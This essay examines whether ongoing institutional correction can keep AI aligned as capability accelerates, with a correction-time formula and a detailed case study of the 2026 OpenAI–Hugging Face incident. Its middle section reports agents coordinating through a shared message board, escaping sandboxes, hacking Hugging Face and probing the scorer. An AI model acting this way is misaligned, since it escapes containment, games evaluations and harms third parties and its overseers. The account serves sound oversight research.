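# Whether alignment as an ongoing process can keep pace with rapid AI progress and superhuman systems

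## Alignment as an ongoing process, and the argument that it will fail

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, and also the name of the research field that works on it. Some researchers train models on human judgements, others test finished models for unwanted behaviour, and others study the rules under which companies and governments should run such systems. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the worry in 1960, before the field existed, when he warned that anyone who uses a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one people really want. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) quotes this passage.

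Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, its purpose has to be right before they start it. If they can keep interfering, a purpose that is slightly wrong at the start may not matter much, because someone will notice and correct it. Much of the disagreement about alignment is over whether people can keep interfering effectively as AI improves, especially with systems that change very quickly or do things their overseers do not understand.

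### The property view and the process view

On the property view, alignment is a feature that a system has or lacks. Developers could build it in and check for it before anyone uses the system. For example, a laboratory tests a sample of an electric kettle against a safety standard, and if the design passes, the family that buys one does not have to supervise it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent critic of AI development, wants that development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes this demand and rejects the property view behind it.

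On the process view, alignment is continuing work by people and institutions who monitor, judge and correct AI systems. Restaurant hygiene works in a similar way. Cooks clean the kitchen every night, an inspector visits occasionally, customers who fall ill complain, and the local authority can close the restaurant. It is safe to eat there because all this keeps happening, and an inspection last spring is weak evidence that the kitchen is clean tonight.

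The two views can overlap, since manufacturers recall faulty kettles and kitchen inspectors check that the fridge works. They differ on whether safety comes mainly from getting a system right before release or from the audits, complaints and repairs that follow, and so on where effort should go.

Process theorists have two main reasons for thinking that alignment is an ongoing process. The first is that people want different things from the same system, and what they want changes, partly because they use it. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which working with an AI assistant changed how writers saw writing and how they did it, which created new requirements for the next generation of assistants. The second is that a system in use is exposed to people, tasks and rules that its testers never saw. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026)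 therefore describes alignment in use as "not a state the model enters once".

Despite the similar name, the process view of alignment is unrelated to process supervision, a training method in which a grader scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. For example, a model that reaches the right sum through a wrong step loses credit for that step. A developer could use process supervision while holding either view of alignment.

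A fast takeoff and superhuman systems would put the most strain on alignment as an ongoing process. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades. People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. A superhuman system outperforms the best people at a task, so its work may be hard for them to check. The term applies to individual tasks. Chess programs are superhuman at chess, and a grandmaster who dislikes one of their moves may have to see the rest of the game to learn whether it was good. Superintelligence is much broader. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect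 that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

### What process theorists claim

Process theorists agree on the word "process" and rather less on who carries it out.

Shen and colleagues argue that alignment involves users and society as well as developers. They reviewed 411 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024 and concluded that much of the field treats alignment as a static, one-way process of setting AI's objectives to match human ones. They propose "bidirectional alignment", which combines two efforts. The first is the familiar work of training, steering and customising AI to human specifications. The second, which they call aligning humans to AI, means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. Because humans and AI change each other, they write, alignment needs continuous oversight and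 updating.

Shen and colleagues address superhuman AI more than rapid AI progress. They list as a known challenge that people may find complex AI behaviour slow or impossible to evaluate. They also observe that most of the human-AI collaboration studies in their sample assumed an AI less capable than its user, and that this may not remain true. Their long-term agenda includes research into how people can check results in tasks beyond their own abilities, override mechanisms that let an operator halt a system, and autonomous monitoring tools for when real-time human oversight becomes too hard. The agenda does not address the speed of AI progress. The workshop proposal *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), which continues the bidirectional programme, largely omits it too, though it lists "strategies for sustaining alignment over time" among its topics.

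McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reached a similar definition by another route in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They coded 172 papers by theme and defined value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". Before the full coding stage, they excluded papers that dealt mainly with AI governance. The process they describe is therefore mainly between people and machines, with a lesser role for regulators and auditors, so the paper should be cited with care as support for the claim that institutions can keep AI aligned.

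LaCroix (2026) puts institutions at the centre of alignment in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The paper starts from the economists' principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, such as an employer) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose conduct it cannot fully see or control. Delegation to an AI system can go wrong in three ways: the objective that developers give the system is a poor stand-in for what they want, the people responsible lack the information to check it, or the people affected want incompatible things. A system can be well aligned with its owner and badly aligned with the public. On this account, alignment is always partial and relative to somebody, and talk of "solving" it is a category mistake, because it is a class of problems that arise to a greater or lesser degree. Institutions can only manage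 these problems, through review boards, liability rules, audits, incident reports, independent evaluators and public consultation.

LaCroix's scaling hypothesis is that alignment gets harder as AI systems become more general, spread to more settings, and affect a wider range of people. Larger models are also harder to interpret, audit and verify, and there may be no feasible way to verify very complex ones. LaCroix contrasts these systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is comparatively easy to align because its target is narrow and it has few direct stakeholders. This argument covers the size and reach of AI systems but not how quickly they grow.

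The charge that "solving" alignment is a category mistake also appears in online discussions of AI safety, sometimes with a comparison to peace between countries or a marriage, which people maintain but never solve. This version is more direct about power than LaCroix's. Its proponents accept that advanced systems would be smarter, faster and more numerous than the people trying to correct them, and conclude that the correction must never stop. They mostly don't explain how the weaker side could keep correcting the stronger one.

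The "institutions" in *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) are inside the AI itself. Chai compares present training methods to a city without property rights, where order depends on a policeman watching every transaction, and proposes an AI made of five modules (exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules, adaptation) that compete for computing resources. The designer sets how strongly each module supports or restrains the others, so that the system itself penalises misbehaviour. If the AI fabricates a plausible answer, for instance, the knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts, the rules module adds a penalty, and the modules behind the fabrication get fewer resources in later rounds. The case for this design rests on an analogy with economics and on Chai's own companion papers, so it is still a proposal rather than a demonstrated method.

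In Chai's scheme, people still choose the modules, which happens rarely, set the strengths of the links occasionally, and watch the balance all the time. A rules module whose share of resources falls towards zero would be a warning sign. Chai calls human oversight "a permanent structural requirement" and holds that alignment is a matter of governance for as long as the system operates. Yet Chai also wants alignment to be a property of the system's internal organisation, which puts the paper somewhere between the two views. The paper does not discuss takeoff or superhuman systems. Its closest remark is that an autonomous agent taking thousands of steps does more than any person can meaningfully supervise.

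Despite its title, the 2022 paper *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* is even further from the process view. Under its proposal, the AI's own aims change, and designers write a higher-level function that guides them towards an equilibrium that produces acceptable behaviour. Because the designers do this work in advance, the proposal belongs at least half to the property view.

Of all these writers, Zeng and colleagues address superhuman AI most directly. They expect superintelligence to improve itself recursively, at an exponential rate that humans cannot monitor or control, and they think direct human supervision will be infeasible. They note that alignment research and governance are already struggling to keep pace. They propose "super co-alignment", in which humans and superintelligent systems shape a shared set of values together over repeated rounds. It has two parts. External oversight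 would use automated tools to detect and explain misaligned behaviour, with people keeping the final decision. Intrinsic alignment would give AI a sense of self, an understanding of other minds and something like empathy, so that it considers human well-being unprompted. They want developers to start on both while AI is still controllable, and they admit that nothing guarantees harmony between people and superintelligence afterwards. They offer only early experiments for the parts their proposal depends on most, above all machine empathy.

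### The correction cycle

All of these accounts except the 2022 paper require a way to find and repair faults in a running system. One round of this is a correction cycle, which has five steps: noticing an error, finding its cause, deciding what to do, doing it, and checking that it worked. The correction time is how long one cycle takes.

LaCroix's example of predictive policing illustrates the steps. Police forces use software that forecasts where crime will occur and send officers there. The software learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been more than where crime happens. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, so the software rates them as riskier and police send more officers. To correct this, someone first has to notice that the same districts keep ranking highest. An analyst has to trace the pattern to the arrest records instead of, say, a coding fault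 or a real difference in crime. A police chief or city council has to decide whether to change the data, limit the software's use or drop it. Engineers have to carry out the decision. Then someone has to check that the new forecasts no longer follow the patrols, which takes time because it requires new data.

Different people carry out different steps of the correction. LaCroix points out that the communities most affected have the least access to correcting the model, so the people best placed to notice the error are far removed from those with the authority to act on it, and each handover adds to the correction time. Every week that the software runs, new arrests enter the records it learns from, so a two-year correction cycle has more to undo than a two-month one.

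Chai's conditions for a correctable system fit the same scheme. People must be able to see the system's state, or they cannot find the cause of a problem. Drift must produce a detectable signal, or people will not notice it. The system must also respond in the intended direction when people adjust it. Chai's maxim, "design for correctability, not for correctness", would suit most process theorists.

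### The objection in four premises

The case against relying on this cycle runs as follows.

1. A process secures alignment only if people notice, judge and mend each error in time.
2. AI may change faster than institutions can complete those steps.
3. People may be unable to judge what superhuman systems do.
4. Some errors are beyond mending once they have happened.

Conclusion: the process alone cannot secure alignment.

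Premise 1 is best read as covering only errors serious enough to put a system that keeps making them out of line with what people want in something that matters. A chatbot's misspelling of a name, for example, would not count.

Premise 2 is about correction time. If one correction cycle takes twelve months and a developer releases a new model every three, four newer models will be out by the time anyone knows whether the repair to the first one worked, and each may have faults of its own. Institutions can run several cycles in parallel, which lets them handle more errors at once but doesn't shorten the delay.

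Premise 3 would cause trouble however fast or slow AI progress is. If nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, the cycle does not start, because its first step is noticing that something is wrong. Even if someone starts it, perhaps on a lucky suspicion, checking the repair also requires telling good results from bad.

The words "in time" matter mainly because of Premise 4. If people could eventually correct every error, slow institutions and poor judges would still succeed, though the harm done in the meantime might be enough by itself to condemn the process. But when an error can become permanent, people have to correct it before it does, so delay or misjudgement can lead to failure. Premise 4 also supports the argument without the other two premises, because even a quick and well-informed process cannot correct an error that is permanent from the moment it occurs.

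The conclusion is only that nobody can count on the process in advance, which is how "secure" should be read here. It does not predict that the process will fail, since premises 2 and 3 contain the word "may", and a person could accept it and still expect things to turn out well. It is also limited to the process "alone". AI systems that help with the judging, a slower pace of development, or rules and triggers that institutions settle beforehand might supply what the process lacks.

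### Which premises process theorists accept

Premise 1 is hard for a process theorist to reject, since it describes what the process is for. Chai and LaCroix would both loosen it. Chai asks only that misalignment be costly, detectable and correctable, and expects some of it to persist. LaCroix goes further and holds that alignment is always partial, so neither a process nor a built-in property secures it. On that reading the conclusion is true but is not much of an objection to the process view, and what matters is whether institutions can keep a system "aligned enough". A critic can still restate the premise to say that institutions keep a system aligned enough only if they catch, in time, the errors that would push it too far out of alignment.

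Zeng and colleagues accept premise 2 outright. Chai accepts that institutions can fall behind what they govern, citing the 2008 financial crisis, when market rules had failed to adapt to securitisation, derivatives and shadow banking. Chai does not ask whether AI would move faster than finance did. Shen and colleagues and LaCroix say that oversight must adapt as models change, but they do not compare how fast the two change, even though much of the process view depends on that comparison.

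Premise 3 has the widest support. Zeng and colleagues state it for superintelligence, and LaCroix states a version for any sufficiently complex system, superhuman or not. Shen and colleagues treat it as a research problem that better interfaces and monitoring tools might ease. Chai gives up on judging every action and hopes people can judge the system's overall balance instead. This would answer the premise if the signals Chai wants to monitor proved reliable.

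The literature on premise 4 is thin. Shen and colleagues report that some researchers fear existential catastrophe. LaCroix wants systems that people can have "corrected, contested, and re-aligned", which assumes there will be a later chance to do so. Chai warns that a system may drift silently until "it is too late", but does not explore what too late would mean. Zeng and colleagues do take the premise seriously. They write that the consequences could be irreversible, and this shapes their proposal. If people can instil self-understanding and empathy only while AI remains controllable, developers have to get that part of the work substantially right before superintelligence arrives. Their proposal is a leading statement of the process view, yet on this point it requires much the same thing as the property view.

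## How long institutions take to correct an error

Premise 2 is that AI may change faster than institutions can complete a correction cycle. The comparison is between the correction time, T, and the time the capabilities of leading AI systems take to double, D.

### Growth during one correction

If an institution finishes correcting an error a time T after it occurs, and AI capability doubles every D, capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in the meantime. AI systems become twice as capable if T equals D, and eight times as capable if T is three times D.

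The doubling of AI capability is usually measured by the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate (normally 50%). Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic are near four months.

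Suppose is unnecessary here: if the length of task that the best models can do doubles every four months, the central value, then a regulator that writes its tests when they can do one working day of a skilled person's work will face models that can do eight days of it a year later. After 40 months they can do about 1,000 working days, or four years of work, and the regulator probably learns very little from the original tests.

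How much capability can grow before a correction comes too late to be useful depends on the error. Let m be the largest such growth factor. If capability doubles every D months and an institution takes T months to correct the error, it keeps pace when 2^(T/D) ≤ m, or equivalently when T ≤ D × log₂(m). If m is 4, T can be at most twice D. A regulator that needs six months keeps pace when D is four months, because its limit is eight. If D falls to two months, the limit falls to four, and a regulator that still needs six months is too slow.

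The same reasoning applies to any fixed T. If D keeps falling towards zero, D × log₂(m) eventually drops below T, however small T is and however large m is. But if D levels off at two months, a regulator that cuts its correction time to four months can keep pace indefinitely.

Failure can also come suddenly. Suppose the next doubling in capability takes four months and each later one takes nine-tenths as long as the last. Between yearly audits, capability would grow by a factor of about 10 in the first year, 40 in the second and 9,000 in the third. This trend could not continue indefinitely, because it implies infinitely many doublings within 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1). But a regulator who extrapolated from the first two years would badly underestimate growth in the third.

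The table applies the formula to four correction times, with D held constant.

| Correction | T | D = 89 days | D = 4 months | D = 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face incident, from attack to outside reports | 46 days | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| A yearly audit | 12 months | 17 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Illinois's SB 315, from signing to first audits | 18 months | 71 | 23 | 6 |
| EU high-risk duties, from entry into force to application | 40 months | 13,000 | 1,000 | 53 |

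The Illinois figures round the time from July 2026 to 1 January 2028 to 18 months. If the governor signed on the last day of July, the middle value would be 19.

Because D is in the exponent, its value matters much more for long corrections than for short ones. Whether D is three months or seven, capability barely changed during the Hugging Face incident. For the EU duties, the two values give estimates of capability growth that differ by a factor of about 250.

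### The Hugging Face incident, step by step

The July 2026 incident is a useful case for studying how quickly institutions correct errors because OpenAI, which was at fault, Hugging Face, the victim, and outside reviewers all published dates. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It ran many agents (copies of a model that act through software tools), each in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without open internet access. Some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents left one another messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt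 of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

Noticing the problem was the slow step at OpenAI. Agents first posted on the message board on 12 May. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the message board's significance.

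People at OpenAI had seen the error 46 days before the attack, and the outside reports came 46 days after the attack. The slow steps were recognising that the error was serious and telling someone who could act on it.

Meanwhile the error reached a new model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes its dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. By Willison's account, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, 16 days after the first sighting, and that model had access to the messages earlier agents had left. OpenAI's report attributes most of the attack to an internal research model whose training overlapped with the message board.

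Hugging Face noticed much sooner. The first confirmed leak from its servers came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Even so, several security tools had raised alarms that nobody connected in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that a severe alarm would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

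**Finding the cause** of the break-in itself took Hugging Face hours instead of the days it would normally have needed, because it used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code, so it switched to an openly available model on its own machines.

OpenAI was slower to realise that it was involved. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI contacted it again about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

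It is harder to establish why the agents behaved this way, and the two reports published on 26 August disagree. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. The difference could affect the repair, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that are studying the scorer.

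Decisions were quick but not always good. The 27 June advice to let the run continue was a bad decision. On 19 July, an alert fired at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37.

Carrying out the correction took from hours to ten days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of research models involved. On 29 July, it shut down one more version it had missed.

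Checking was the weakest step. OpenAI had already tried a repair before the attack. When heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory out on 4 July, engineers rebuilt it, removed the shared password and blocked the flaws they knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to get out through the rebuilt system failed, and evaluations resumed the next day. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

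The review by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so nobody outside the company had checked the second repair by 26 August either. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. The 46 days in the table are a lower limit because the cycle was not complete when they ended.

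The growth factor also depends on the starting date. If T runs from the sighting on 26 May, it doubles to 92 days and the growth factor rises from 1.3 to 1.7. The attack still happened, even though T is shorter than a four-month D in both cases.

### Why laws take longer

Legal scholars were discussing this gap well before the current generation of AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor, called it the "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that the gap exists because many legal frameworks assume that technology stands still, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower. In terms of the formula, T was rising while D was falling.

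American privacy law shows how long a correction can take. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount that in 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended general principles for handling personal data, including that no database should be secret. Congress put the principles into a 1974 law that covered only federal agencies. After that it legislated one sector or scandal at a time, protecting video rental records in 1988, for example, after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. More than fifty years after the committee's recommendations, the United States still has no general privacy law.

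Ramzanali and Lenhart call the accumulated patches "regulatory debt", by analogy with the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline and must fix later. Each patch makes the next change harder, so a quick fix that shortens T now may lengthen it for later corrections. They count state AI laws and the emergency curbs that federal officials placed on two companies' models in June 2026 as further debt, though they allow that any one of these may be better than nothing.

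David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and users have built around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. A legislature that acts quickly can therefore fail too, because it may write rules for the wrong harm.

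OpenAI faced a small version of the dilemma that summer. In May, removing one shared password would have made the message board harder to use, but the board looked like a curiosity. By late July everyone understood the problem, and OpenAI had to rebuild a computing cluster and halt the training of a family of models. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are cheap and quick to reverse, which is close to Chai's idea of designing for correctability.

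Existing AI laws set deadlines of different lengths. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), they must also publish a report on their risk assessments no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. Each developer must keep a written safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days.

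Audits are much slower. Independent auditors must examine large developers every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Those states rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

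The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month. With a doubling time D of four months, the original two-year wait would have meant growth by a factor of 64. The 16-month postponement multiplies that by 16.

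Nobody can put a date on T for a federal law in the United States. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks that after the November 2026 elections an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. The president, who opposes binding AI rules, could then veto it, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House of Representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill would get that many votes at present levels of concern.

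### What the formula leaves out

A time horizon measures how long a task a model can finish, and risk can grow faster or slower than that. The formula estimates that the time horizon grew by a factor of 1.3 in the 46 days after the attack. In that period, OpenAI found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A small increase in capability can therefore cross an important threshold.

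Risk can also fall while capability stays the same. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold, equivalent to more than six doublings, when the same model ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. This is the company's own result from a single kind of test, but it is a good reason not to read the 1,000 in the table as a thousandfold increase in danger.

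The formula also leaves out how fast a system acts once something has gone wrong. OpenAI's response on 19 July took five and a half hours, during which capability in the formula's sense did not change. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets (a category that includes passwords and access keys) and took full control of one of the underlying machines. For an error like this, D is irrelevant, and T has to be much shorter than the time the agents need to do damage.

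The two largest numbers in the table reflect how long a law takes to start working, a delay that happens only once. After Illinois's audits begin, the relevant interval is the year between them, which lowers the factor from 23 to 8. The EU's delay will end in December 2027, when its duties begin to apply continuously.

Not every rule needs rewriting whenever capability doubles. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents makes as much sense for a model that works alone for a month as for one that works for an hour. Under the Illinois duty to report on risk before or at each release, companies that release models more often also have to report more often. The long wait before such rules apply is still a drawback, but capability growth during the wait does not make them wrong.

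Rules that depend on the details of current systems are more likely to become outdated. For example, Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. If the framework omits a danger that appeared after the last yearly review, the developer can pass the audit without addressing it.

Companies can respond to problems quickly even when the laws governing them change slowly. Under the monitoring rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when a run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

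An hour is much shorter than four months, so the company easily keeps pace in this part of the cycle. But the targets are OpenAI's own, and they measure time only from when the monitoring detects something. They cover noticing and pausing, but not the time needed to find the cause and check the repair. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, an expense that a company under competitive pressure might be tempted to cut.

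Someone outside the company therefore has to check that the fast cycle works, and for now this depends largely on the company's consent. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They took no payment, credit OpenAI with being very forthcoming, and stand by their conclusions, but they write that fear of discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

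### Which errors premise 2 covers

Premise 2 is weak for errors that a company can recognise and stop on its own. OpenAI shut down the dangerous runs within hours once the right people understood them, and even the public review took less than half of a four-month doubling time. Critics of the process view should be careful about citing the Hugging Face incident for this premise, because OpenAI had 46 days of warning and its staff misjudged what they saw. Slower AI progress would not obviously have changed that, though it might have given them longer to realise their mistake.

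Yearly audits that stay useful until capability has grown fourfold keep pace if capability doubles every seven months, but fall behind if it doubles every four. An institution that falls behind could audit more often, or audit each new model instead of following a yearly schedule.

The premise is strongest for errors that only a legislature can fix, especially when the fix must refer to what current systems can do. Even with a seven-month D, the EU's 40 months allow more than fiftyfold growth. Process theorists can answer that good laws avoid such detail and leave it to faster bodies. This is a fair reply where those bodies exist and have the power to act, but in the United States they mostly do not yet. Errors that a company does not want to correct, such as an inadequate safety framework, therefore have to wait for the legislature.

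## How fast AI could advance

The previous section treated D, the doubling time of AI capability, as constant. The main reason to expect D to keep falling is recursive self-improvement.

### The condition for acceleration

If a company's AI systems do all of its research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the capability of their software doubles the research they do each month. That research produces better software, which does even more research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of capability takes more work than the one before.

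Let R be all the research done so far, S the capability of the software, and r the number of times S doubles when R doubles, so that S is proportional to R^r. To double S, the company has to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But its systems work twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. That factor is below 1, and the loop accelerates, only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research yields more than one doubling of software capability.

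Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If r is 1.5, the next three take 3.2, 2.5 and 2 months, and after ten doublings, or about 17 months, the software is a thousand times as capable. If r is 0.8, the next three take 4.8, 5.7 and 6.7 months, and the same gain takes about eight years. AI does all the research in both cases, so automating research is not enough to produce a fast takeoff. In the earlier example, where each doubling took nine-tenths as long as the last, r is just under 1.2.

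The threshold of 1 applies if research needs only the labour of AI systems, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that model, doubling the labour on the same chips multiplies research input by only 1.4 (the square root of 2), and the loop accelerates only if r exceeds 2. An r of 1.5 would make each doubling take 12% longer than the last. Better software may reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would lower the threshold towards 1.

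Real companies also buy more chips every year. Their progress can speed up even when r is below the threshold, because AI helps them get more out of a growing budget. D would then fall, perhaps by a lot, but it would stop falling once AI's help stopped growing, and rise again if spending slowed.

### Time horizons and controlled trials

METR's time horizons are the best-known public record of how quickly AI capability has grown. According to figures collected by the newsletter Understanding AI, the horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled roughly every five months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and roughly every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

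The three-month figure comes from only two models, and the series can't show whether D is still falling. To estimate a model's horizon, METR gives it tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, that length is near or beyond the longest task METR has, so the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and the assumed shape of the curve. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours.

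METR's tasks are also all software tasks, an area where AI companies work especially hard to improve their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around 2024, when companies introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

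Trials with human participants can test more directly whether AI speeds up skilled work. In an early METR trial, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. METR ran a similar trial with newer tools but could not get a reliable answer, for reasons given in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost those whom AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

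A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the need for a group without AI by comparing two Anthropic models. It randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more, at least on a task with an easily measured result. It does not show how much they speed up a whole research programme, which also involves choosing which problems are worth working on.

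### Measurements inside Anthropic

The feedback loop runs inside companies, partly on models that outsiders can't test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index doesn't measure how much faster the work went. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

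Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which requires the pace of progress to double. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the pace has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would at baseline. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant AI help and with its fastest extended progress without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

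In the public version of its August risk report, which covered the period to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

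METR published its main study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data about test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

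The study relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

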